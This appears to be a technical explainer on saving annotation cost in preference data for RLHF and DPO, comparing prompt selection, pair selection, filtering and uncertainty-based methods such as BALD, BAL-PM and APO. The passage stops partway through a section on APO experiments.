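# Choosing prompts, choosing response pairs and filtering preference data: where each saves annotation cost

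## How preference data are made and where the money goes

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Developers use them late in a language model's training, once the model can produce fluent text and has had some training on good example answers. Comparisons suit that stage because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Training on them is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the annotator is now often another language model.

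Each comparison costs money, and large projects need hundreds of thousands of them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built open models for scoring responses, human annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, and the work ran for about nine months. Researchers have therefore tried to get more out of each judgement. Some choose which prompts to send to an annotator (prompt selection, or active querying). Others generate several responses to a prompt and choose which two the annotator compares (pair selection). A third group discards part of an already labelled dataset before training (filtering, or data pre-selection). These methods cut different costs, and saving money in one place often raises costs elsewhere.

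### One record, from prompt to training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on answers from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The human annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting preference record contains the prompt, the two answers and which one the annotator preferred, but not whether the annotator cared about the right name or just liked the longer, more careful reply.

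Before an annotator can compare two responses, somebody has to pick a prompt from a pool, models have to generate candidate responses, and two of the candidates have to reach the annotator. Two candidates are enough for a label but leave no choice of pair, so experiments on pair selection generate more. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), generates sixteen responses for every label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a data-collection pipeline built mainly at ETH Zurich, takes one response from each of thirty models.

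The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs for *m* candidates, which is 120 for sixteen candidates and 435 for thirty. Labelling them all would also add less information than the count suggests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, people ranked several responses at once, and each ranking yielded every pairwise comparison among them. Comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that, when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

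It also matters which model wrote the candidate responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which is separate from the survey of the same name, makes an important working assumption that the best responses to label are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model in training or from a close relative. By that standard, the PRISM record is of limited use to anyone training a different model. On-policy data also go out of date as the model changes, and the team then has to generate new responses and buy new labels. How much this matters is still open. The textbook notes that the developers of two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, took all their preferred responses from a large Qwen model and all their rejected ones from a tiny Qwen model, on the theory that the gap between two responses matters more than their source.

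Prompt selection happens before labelling, and sometimes before any response exists. Pair selection happens between generation and labelling, and filtering happens between labelling and training. In practice, these methods overlap. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that combines prompt and pair selection. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the model is least sure of its own responses, then keeps the pairs from those prompts whose two responses the model scores furthest apart. Liu and colleagues also describe designs that select a prompt and both its responses together, and some that select the annotator too.

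### How a label becomes a training signal

Nearly all of these methods share one assumption about where a judgement comes from, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Every response has a hidden score, its reward *r*, and the chance that the annotator picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2 and the Zuma answer a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so an annotator picks Ramaphosa with probability 0.73, and about one label in four favors Zuma. A difference of 3 raises the probability to 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. For the same reason,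 many selection rules use the reward margin, which is the difference between the two scores in a pair.

The formula also gives a theoretical reason to choose carefully which pairs to label. For a linear reward model, Liu and colleagues write the information in one comparison as the product of two factors. The first is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that A wins. It is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, 0.20 when they differ by 1 and under 0.05 when they differ by 3. The second factor grows with how much the two responses differ in the features the reward model uses. A label whose outcome was 95 percent certain beforehand costs as much as any other but adds little information. Two nearly identical responses also add little, because the second factor is close to zero. By this measure, the best pairs to pay for are quite different responses whose order is hard to predict.

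However, computing *p* requires the rewards the developer is trying to learn, so every rule of this kind relies on estimates. The argument is also about fitting a reward model, and the same pairs may not be the best ones for training a language model. Melikidze and colleagues get their best results from pairs with a large predicted gap.

Training on the labels can take two routes. On the older one, the developer first fits a reward model by minimising this loss, averaged over all records:

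$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the response that won the comparison and *y_l* the one that lost. The term *r_φ*(*x*, *y*) is the score the reward model currently gives a response, and φ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The sigmoid converts the score difference into the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label, and the negative logarithm converts that probability into a penalty. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 and the Zuma answer 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is 1.31. In a second stage, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while a separate penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point, the reference model.

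Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The second stage just described, maximising reward minus β times a measure of drift (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), has an exact solution. The ideal model π* takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

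*Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopelessly expensive. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of the ideal one gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

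$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

This is the reward-model loss with a different score. The ratio ρ is a response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model (ρ_w for the winner, ρ_l for the loser), and the response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of ρ. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07, the margin is 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

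Two features of this loss matter for selection. First, the model and its reference are usually identical at the start of training, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same margin. A rule that ranks pairs by implicit reward therefore can't distinguish them until the model has had some training. Second, Rafailov and colleagues show that the loss weights each pair's gradient by σ of the loser's implicit reward minus the winner's. A pair the model already orders correctly by a margin of 3 gets a weight of 0.05, and a pair it orders wrongly by the same margin gets 0.95. This weighting is sensible if the label is right, but a mislabelled pair is likely to be among those with the largest weights, which is one reason to expect that removing some labelled pairs could help.

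### The cost sum

The total cost of a preference-training run is roughly

$$C = c_{\text{gen}}\,G + c_{\text{score}}\,S + c_{\text{label}}\,L + c_{\text{train}}\,T$$

where *G* is the number of responses generated, *S* the number of responses the selection rule scores, *L* the number of labels bought and *T* the number of pairs used in training. Each *c* is the cost of one unit. The scoring term includes the upkeep of whatever does the scoring, since many rules need a model that the developer refreshes after each batch of labels.

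The table gives the counts for a purchase of *n* labels. Prompt selection draws on a pool of *N* prompts, pair selection generates *m* candidates per prompt, and the filter keeps a fraction *f* of the pairs.

| | Responses generated | Responses scored | Labels bought | Pairs trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 2*n* | 0 | *n* | *n* |
| Prompt selection | 2*N* | 2*N* | *n* | *n* |
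| Pair selection | *mn* | *mn* | *n* | *n* |
| Filtering | 2*n* | 2*n* | *n* | *fn* |

For the same *n*, both kinds of selection cost more than random choice. They save money only if the chosen labels are good enough that a smaller *n* reaches the same quality. Prompt selection has the 2*N* entry because the rule in Oh and colleagues estimates the model's uncertainty from sampled responses, so it must generate responses even for prompts it then rejects. Their selection arm took about twenty times as long per round as random choice. A rule that reads only the prompt could avoid the 2*N* entry. If the pool consists of ready-made comparisons, the responses already exist, so there is no generation cost.

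Melikidze and colleagues report that their thirty-candidate pipeline used about 600 GPU-hours to generate responses, 600 for a language model to judge them and 32 for the selection loop. The experiment required judging all thirty responses to each prompt, but a real deployment would need to judge only the selected two. That would take about 40 GPU-hours, a fifteenth as much, and generation would then make up nearly nine tenths of the total. As Melikidze and colleagues note, the pipeline reduces labelling but not generation. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a label costs relative to a response, which differs greatly between human and model annotators.

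Unlike prompt and pair selection, filtering still shows *n* labels in its row, because the discarded pairs were paid for before the filter ran. Filtering can reduce training, and it may also improve the result by removing bad records. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 pairs beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Those pairs were 1.8 percent of a curated mixture of 16 million, which had to be collected first. A team can fairly ignore that expense if it downloads a public dataset, but not if it commissions its own labels. If a filter's score does not depend on which response won, a developer could in principle compute it before labelling and never buy the labels it would discard. The filter would then be a form of pair or prompt selection.

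### Who gives the labels

Most experiments on these methods use a model as annotator because it is cheaper and faster than people. It also makes selection rules easier to compare. Each rule needs labels on different pairs, so using human annotators would mean buying new labels for every rule tested. Melikidze and colleagues had a large Qwen model score about 1.8 million responses once, on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and then used the stored scores to test each selection rule. In each pair, the response with the higher average score was labeled as preferred. The model's agreement with human annotators was 62.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of comparisons. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and 100 percent is unrealistic because people also disagree with each other.

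Asghari and colleagues go further and simulate a fallible person. Their annotator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, converts the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and draws the label at random with that probability, so a response that scores one point lower still wins 27 percent of the time. They made the simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter model being trained because human preferences may well be more complicated than a small model can represent. An annotator no more complex than the model being trained would make the learning problem too easy. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), an earlier experiment, used a large simulator for the same reason. Its simulator was a reward model based on Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's preference data.

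Even so, the simulated errors follow the formula that the learner assumes, and real errors may not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists findings from psychology that people tire, are swayed by the order of the questions, and form some of their preferences only while answering. People also tend to reward a confident tone over factual accuracy, which is harder to check. Selection can make these problems worse, because a rule that picks the pairs whose answers are least predictable sends people the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. A tired annotator's reply to such a pair may be close to noise, whereas a model judge gives a clear answer every time.

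According to the textbook's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Buying more labels averages out noise, but not a bias that every label shares. The evaluation may also miss this bias. Asghari and colleagues, for example, use the same simulator to supply the training labels and to measure win rate, the share of comparisons a trained model wins against its starting point. A saving measured this way is in simulated labels, and it would take a further experiment to find out whether it carries over to people.

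### Why random selection is the yardstick

When a model trained on a selected quarter of a dataset matches one trained on all of it, the selection method may have found the valuable quarter, or the dataset may have been four times larger than necessary, so that any quarter would have worked. Interpreting a claimed saving in labels therefore requires a random baseline, which is the same training with the same number of labels on items drawn at random.

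Random selection can also work well. It costs almost nothing and covers the whole range of prompts and responses, which a rule based on one kind of uncertainty may fail to do. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, which deals largely with games and robotics, reports that uncertainty-based rules often beat random choice, but that random choice did about as well in some well-known experiments. Recent results with language models are less favorable to selection rules. Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from their rule. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, three established rules from the theory of sequential choice produced worse DPO training data than random pairs did, though two new rules did much better.

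A fair random baseline differs from the selective method only in how the data are chosen and keeps everything else the same, including the prompt pool, the source of the responses, the annotator and the training recipe. If the selective arm trains on fresh on-policy responses and the random arm on old ones, the comparison mixes the effect of selection with the effect of fresher responses. One random draw may also be too few. In some of Oh and colleagues' settings, a few random runs collapsed and others did not, so a single run could have made either method look better than it was.

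Comparing methods at the same number of labels can be misleading when the annotator is a model. The Qwen judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* takes four calls to score one response, one for each quality, so a random pair needs eight. The recipe behind UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, scores four responses per prompt and so needs sixteen. Judging thirty candidates to pick the best and worst needs 120. All three procedures produce one preference pair per prompt, so counting pairs alone would make them look equally expensive.

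## Uncertainty sampling on recorded human judgements: a null result and a later gain

Researchers were choosing comparisons by uncertainty before they applied RLHF to large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on human choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They fitted a group of three reward models, called an ensemble, and gave each a different random sample of the labels collected so far. Where the models disagree, the labels probably don't yet determine the answer. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show people, had each model predict the winners, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

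To check whether this helped, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with pairs chosen at random. They took the labels from each task's true score instead of from people, using 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. The results were mixed, and they reported that their rule, which they called a crude approximation, made performance worse on some tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving later put the share of tasks that benefited at around three quarters. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) went back to choosing clips at random, because choosing them by ensemble uncertainty had worked no better and had slowed down the reward model's updates.

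There was also little money to save. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Judging text is much slower. Gleave and Irving assumed that comparing two summaries of a document takes five minutes. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work.

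### Two reasons for an uncertain prediction

A reward model may give two responses even odds because it has seen too few similar comparisons. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels would fix it. Or people may be split, perhaps because one summary is shorter and the other more complete. This is aleatoric uncertainty. More labels would show how evenly people divide, but wouldn't make the next person's choice easier to predict. Preference data contain a lot of aleatoric uncertainty. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, put the usual agreement between labellers at 60 to 75 percent.

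An ensemble gives a way to estimate the two separately. Suppose its *K* members give probabilities *p*₁ to *p_K* that response A wins, with average *p̄*. The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how unpredictable a two-way outcome is, from 0 for a certain result to 0.693 for a coin toss:

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \text{epistemic}$$

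The difference is large only when the members are individually confident and contradict each other. It equals the information that a label should add, on average, about the model's parameters. Ranking items by it is known as BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Here are three invented pairs with a four-member ensemble:

| | Members' probabilities that A wins | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
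|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are split | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Members contradict each other | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Members agree on A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest selection rule, ranks pairs by total uncertainty, so it doesn't distinguish between the top two rows. A developer who relies on it will spend part of the budget on pairs whose labels are close to random, and each of those labels records little more than which annotator was assigned the pair. Some work in robotics and games has used a worse rule. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that ranking queries by the members' average entropy, the middle term of the formula, selects the questions whose answers are most random.

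Near-ties can still be worth annotating. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that they are the informative pairs as long as the model can't yet predict which response is better. How well the formula isolates epistemic uncertainty also depends on the ensemble. If all four members confidently make the same wrong prediction for a pair, the formula gives that pair an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

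### An ensemble that did no better than random

Gleave and Irving tested these ideas on comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected for an earlier summarization project. In each one, a person had chosen between two machine-written summaries of the same Reddit post. The training set had 92,858 comparisons and the test set had 50,719. Because the labels already existed, requesting one meant revealing it to the model. This kept the noise of real human judgement but restricted the selection rules to pairs already in the pool, and Gleave and Irving warn that newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

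Their main model, a small relative of DeepMind's Gopher, had 417 million parameters. To build each ensemble member, they copied the pretrained model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one and trained the whole network on the comparisons. They also randomly gave each comparison a weight of two or zero for each member, so every member learned from a different half of the data. For each label, they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that scored highest, up to 4,096 labels.

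They compared three selection rules with random choice. The first was uncertainty sampling. The second chose the comparison on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities had the highest variance, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. The third was Thompson sampling, which picks one member at random and chooses the item to which that member gives the highest reward. Many draws use many different members, so the choices reflect the range of reward models that still fit the data.

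Across five training runs, none of the rules was significantly more accurate than random choice. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on a separate set of 2,284 comparisons of news article summaries.

Gleave and Irving explain the failure of uncertainty sampling as described in the table. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning they were right about as often as their confidence implied. But aleatoric uncertainty varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. This can't explain why variance and Thompson sampling also failed, since both use the disagreement between ensemble members.

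They therefore tested whether an ensemble's disagreement about a pair predicts its error on that pair. They trained a model on all the human labels, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them compute each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, with 42 members, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only 13 percent of the variance in error. Larger models did modestly better, while training the members on different samples of the data made no significant difference.

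Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike. All started as copies of one pretrained model and stayed close to it, so they tended to share its mistakes. Most earlier successes with ensembles came from models trained from scratch. Starting from a pretrained model greatly reduces the number of labels a developer needs, but if Gleave and Irving are right, it also weakens the signal for choosing which labels to collect. They suggest pretraining several separate models, which would be expensive, or finding a compact way to imitate an ensemble of thousands.

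The experiment had little room to show a gain. Even with the full training set, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 61.8 percent of test comparisons, give or take 3 points, and guessing would give 50 percent. That left a range of about 12 points for any rule to improve on, and randomly chosen labels would have covered some of it. The result rules out a large benefit from these rules on this task but is weaker evidence against a small one.

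### Adding spread across prompts

Melo and colleagues at Oxford reused the same human comparisons and the same split into training and test data. They thought earlier attempts had failed partly because of redundancy. The training pool has only about 14,000 distinct Reddit posts, so each has six or seven comparisons on average. If the members of an ensemble disagree about one pair of summaries of a post, they are likely to disagree about other pairs from that post.

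Redundancy matters more when a team chooses many comparisons at once. Annotation teams choose hundreds from one set of scores, because many people label in parallel and retraining after each label would take too long. A team could estimate how much a whole batch would teach the model, allowing for overlap, but there are so many possible batches that even approximations are slow. BALD instead takes the comparisons with the highest individual scores. In the first batch it selected for Melo and colleagues, some posts appeared more than ten times, and over the whole run only about 70 percent of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

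Their own rule, BAL-PM, adds a term for how much a prompt would widen the range of prompts already selected:

$$\text{score}(x, y_1, y_2) = U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

*U* is the epistemic uncertainty defined above. The bracket uses a language model's internal representation of each prompt, a list of numbers that is close to those of similar prompts. *D*(*x*) is twice the distance from prompt *x* to its 13th nearest neighbour among all available prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. *n*(*x*) counts the prompts within that neighbourhood that the rule has already selected, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. The constants *d* and β set how strongly crowding affects the score. At the chosen values, 1 and 0.01, the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by a further 0.005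 and the third by a further 0.0033.

To build a batch, the algorithm picks the comparison with the highest score, raises the count *n* for every nearby prompt, and repeats until it has 320 comparisons. The uncertainty scores stay fixed while the batch is built, so each step is quick. Melo and colleagues then revealed the 320 labels, retrained the ensemble from scratch and started the next batch. After 75 rounds they had used 24,000 labels. For almost the whole run, no batch contained the same prompt twice.

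They also built the ensemble differently. They ran an unchanged language model with 7 billion parameters once over every prompt and response and stored the resulting representations. Each ensemble member was an adapter, a small network with two hidden layers that took those representations as input. Computing the representations took a few hours, and an experiment then took about a day on one GPU.

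BAL-PM needed 33 percent fewer labels than random choice to predict the Reddit comparisons equally well, and 68 percent fewer for the news comparisons, which the models had not trained on. BALD alone gave no benefit on Reddit, as Gleave and Irving had found, though it did help on news. Melo and colleagues also tried three randomized versions of BALD, which spread out their choices by sampling from the uncertainty scores, and BAL-PM beat all three on both datasets. It also beat rules based on a text's improbability under the language model, on extreme predicted rewards, and on dropout, which switches off random parts of one network as a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute.

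In their further tests, BAL-PM did worse when they removed either the uncertainty term or the spread term, so both terms contributed to the gain. It also did much worse when they replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty. This is direct evidence, on human labels, that confusing the two kinds of uncertainty wastes part of the budget.

Newer methods make the same distinction. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) requests labels for prompts where ensemble members favor different responses, but discards pairs where each member gives the two responses a nearly equal chance of being preferred. It achieved higher win rates than three other training methods with the same number of labels. However, those labels came from a reward model. AERO also trains on extra pairs that the ensemble labels itself, so its higher win rates can't be attributed to selection alone.

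### How much of the saving comes from selection

With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a preference model trained on all 92,858, a roughly fourfold reduction. Random choice would probably have achieved most of that reduction. If the one-third saving over random choice also held at this point, random choice would have needed about 36,000 labels. On that estimate, random choice would have saved 57,000 of the 69,000 labels, and BAL-PM's selection rule saved the other 12,000.

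For human annotators, 12,000 labels still matter, because at Gleave and Irving's five minutes each they take 1,000 hours, against roughly a day of computing. The experiment generated no new responses because the pool already had them. It did use 33,083 labelled validation comparisons, which Melo and colleagues needed to decide when to stop training and to tune the constants in the formula. A team starting without any labels would have to pay for a validation set too, though a much smaller one would probably be enough.

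The saving is also in labels for a model that predicts preferences, and Melo and colleagues did not use that model to train a language model. Their evidence that better prediction leads to better responses comes from earlier work and from a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are single numbers.

### Whether the two results conflict

Gleave and Irving's variance rule and BALD, which Melo and colleagues tested, both rank comparisons by how much the ensemble members disagree, and neither beat random choice on the Reddit data. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason, because BALD still gave no benefit when Melo and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM saved 31 to 33 percent at every size.

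The reason disagreement alone fails is less clear. Gleave and Irving blame shared pretraining, but Melo and colleagues' adapters share even more, since they all read the same stored representations. Their disagreement was still useful once the spread term prevented repetition. Perhaps small networks trained from scratch can differ more than copies of a large pretrained one. Unlike Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues did not compare disagreement with known errors, so we don't know whether their uncertainty estimates were better. Simulated control tasks provide some evidence that better estimates help. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tracked a reward model's uncertainty within a small subspace of its parameters. Their method matched or beat ensembles and dropout on both calibration and the number of labels needed.

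Redundant batches are a good explanation for BALD's failure but a weaker one for Gleave and Irving's. BALD took the top 320 comparisons from a pool of about 92,000, or one in 290, and near-copies cluster at the extreme end of a ranking. Gleave and Irving took the best of 16 random comparisons, which would seldom include two about the same post. Repetition could still build up over 4,096 labels, but more slowly. Their milder selection also limited the possible gain, even with good uncertainty estimates.

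The two teams also measured success differently. Gleave and Irving reported accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model picked the same winner as the person. Melo and colleagues reported log-likelihood, which also depends on how confident the model was. If people clearly prefer a response, a model that gives it a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 and one that gives it 0.6 scores about −0.5, although accuracy counts both as correct. Log-likelihood is more sensitive and suits data on which people disagree, but a model can improve on it without picking more winners correctly. BAL-PM might therefore have shown a smaller gain, or none, in Gleave and Irving's experiment, which also stopped at about a sixth as many labels.

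How much of the 33 percent saving carries over to other data depends on how repetitive the pool is. This pool had six or seven comparisons per post, so there was a lot of repetition to avoid. Many preference datasets have only one comparison per prompt, so a spread term has less repetition to remove. A developer could also avoid repeats by drawing at random and skipping posts that already have a label. Melo and colleagues did not include that baseline, so some of the saving they credit to BAL-PM may be available without an ensemble. Their result also does not show that rules based on a language model's own confidence work, such as the one Oh and colleagues tested.

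## Choosing prompts by reward uncertainty: APO and ADPO

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a formula gives its uncertainty, so a single model can replace the ensemble. Two methods from February 2024 start from this formula. Active Preference Optimization (APO) labels the most uncertain comparisons first. Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO) goes through the comparisons in order, requests a label when the model's prediction is uncertain, and otherwise trains on that prediction.

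### Measuring which directions the labels have covered

The formula needs each response as a list of numbers, its features φ(*x*, *y*). Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, get these numbers from a language model with its last layer removed. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights θ. Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison then matters only through its feature difference *z*:

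$$z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2), \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$$

Suppose there are two features, length and politeness. If two responses differ only in length, a label on them gives information about the weight on length and none about the weight on politeness. A matrix *V* records which directions the labels have covered. It starts as a multiple λ of the identity matrix and gains one term per label:

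$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top, \qquad \lVert z\rVert_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}$$

The second expression is the uncertainty of a comparison. It is the length of *z*, shrunk in the directions where *V* is large.

With λ = 1 and no labels yet, every comparison whose feature difference has norm 1 has an uncertainty of 1. A label on a pair that differs only in length, with *z* = (1, 0), adds 1 to the top-left entry of *V*. The uncertainty of another such pair then falls to √(1/2), or about 0.71, while that of a pair that differs only in politeness stays at 1. The table continues to three labels and includes a pair that differs in both features.

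| Labels so far | Diagonal of *V* | Length only (1, 0) | Mixed (0.6, 0.8) | Politeness only (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One on length | 2, 1 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Two on length | 3, 1 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Two on length, one on politeness | 3, 2 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

APO always chooses the comparison with the highest uncertainty, so after two labels on length it would choose the politeness pair. A label on the mixed pair gives information about both weights, so if that label came first, the length pair's uncertainty would fall to 0.91 and the politeness pair's to 0.82.

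Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule measures only epistemic uncertainty. Once the labels have covered a direction, a pair in that direction scores low even if people disagree about it. The score also depends on the length of *z*, so at the start, when *V* is λ times the identity, APO picks the pairs whose features differ most.

*V* doesn't depend on the annotator's answers, so if the features are fixed, a developer could list every comparison to buy before anyone labels the first one. The theoretical version of APO does use the answers, because it multiplies each term in the sum by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current estimate of the probability that the first response wins. Das and colleagues dropped this weight in their experiments because *V* is quicker to update without it.

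### Fifty random labels and one rare prompt

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a model badly wrong on some prompt. Their example has *N* prompts with two possible responses each. The feature difference between the better and the worse response is (1, 0) on all but one prompt, and (−1/2, √3/2) on the remaining prompt. The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), with α = 2 ln(*N* − 1), so the better response scores α/2 higher than the worse one on every prompt.

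With 1,001 prompts, α is 13.8 and the lead is 6.9, so an annotator picks the better response with probability 0.999. Now let the learner buy 50 labels on random prompts. It misses the rare prompt every time with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^{50} = 0.951$$

and, given that, all 50 labels favor the better response with the same probability. Both things happen with probability 0.905.

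The labels then contain information about the first weight only. The best-fitting weights of the permitted size are (13.8, 0), which rank the responses correctly on all 1,000 common prompts. On the rare prompt they predict a margin of −6.9 when the true margin is +6.9, so the model confidently prefers the wrong response.

APO's rule would need two labels here. Suppose it starts with a common prompt, again with λ = 1. Uncertainty then drops to 0.71 for the common prompts but only to 0.94 for the rare one, so APO chooses the rare prompt next. If both labels favor the better response, the best-fitting weights equal the true ones.

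However, the theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. The random learner loses 6.9 units of reward there and nothing anywhere else, an average of 0.007 per prompt. A developer who measured win rate on randomly drawn prompts wouldn't notice the loss. The worst case is the right measure for someone who fears a rare but serious mistake, such as a wrong answer to an unusual medical question, but it is a poor guide to average quality. The example is also as unfavorable to random choice as possible, since 1,000 of its prompts carry identical information.

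In the version they published in 2025, Das and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem applies when the label budget is far smaller than the number of prompts. They also add a lower bound for every possible method. With *d* features and *T* labels, no method can guarantee a worst-prompt loss that shrinks faster than *d*/√*T*, so halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many labels. Up to logarithmic factors, APO guarantees

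$$d\sqrt{\kappa / T}$$

where κ is the largest value that 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) can take. κ is enormous if the model could be nearly certain about some pairs. In the example with 1,001 prompts it is about a million, and for 50 labels the formula gives roughly 280, although the worst loss anyone could suffer is 6.9. The guarantee describes how the loss falls when labels are very plentiful. It doesn't explain good results with few labels, so the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

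### APO against random choice

Das and colleagues first tested APO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2, a small early language model, wrote continuations, and a sentiment classifier acted as the annotator, always labeling the more positive of two texts as the better one. From a pool of 5,000 comparisons, a reward model trained on 250 (5 percent) chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 (40 percent) chosen at random. They then used reward models to train GPT-2 itself. The version based on 500 APO labels beat the version based on 2,000 random labels in 60 percent of comparisons, as judged by the same classifier.

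This reduces the reward model's labels at least eightfold compared with random choice. BAL-PM reduced labels by a third when tested on recorded human judgements. But the IMDb task is much easier, because its annotator always gave consistent labels and the preference concerned a single quality that a model trained on film reviews probably represents well.

APO may also have benefited from initially favoring pairs with large feature differences, which in this task may be the pairs with the clearest difference in sentiment. A baseline that selected pairs by the size of their feature difference, without the matrix *V*, would show how much *V* adds.

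The second experiment used Anthropic-HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma as the language model. A larger reward model, built on Mistral-7B, stood in for the true preferences. Das and colleagues sorted the comparisons by that model's reward margin and built a training pool of 8,000. Of these, 4,500 had a margin between −1 and 1, 2,500 between 1 and 3, and 1,000 above 3. Pairs in the first group, the closest ones, made up 56 percent of the pool, compared with about 43 percent of the comparisons they had sorted.

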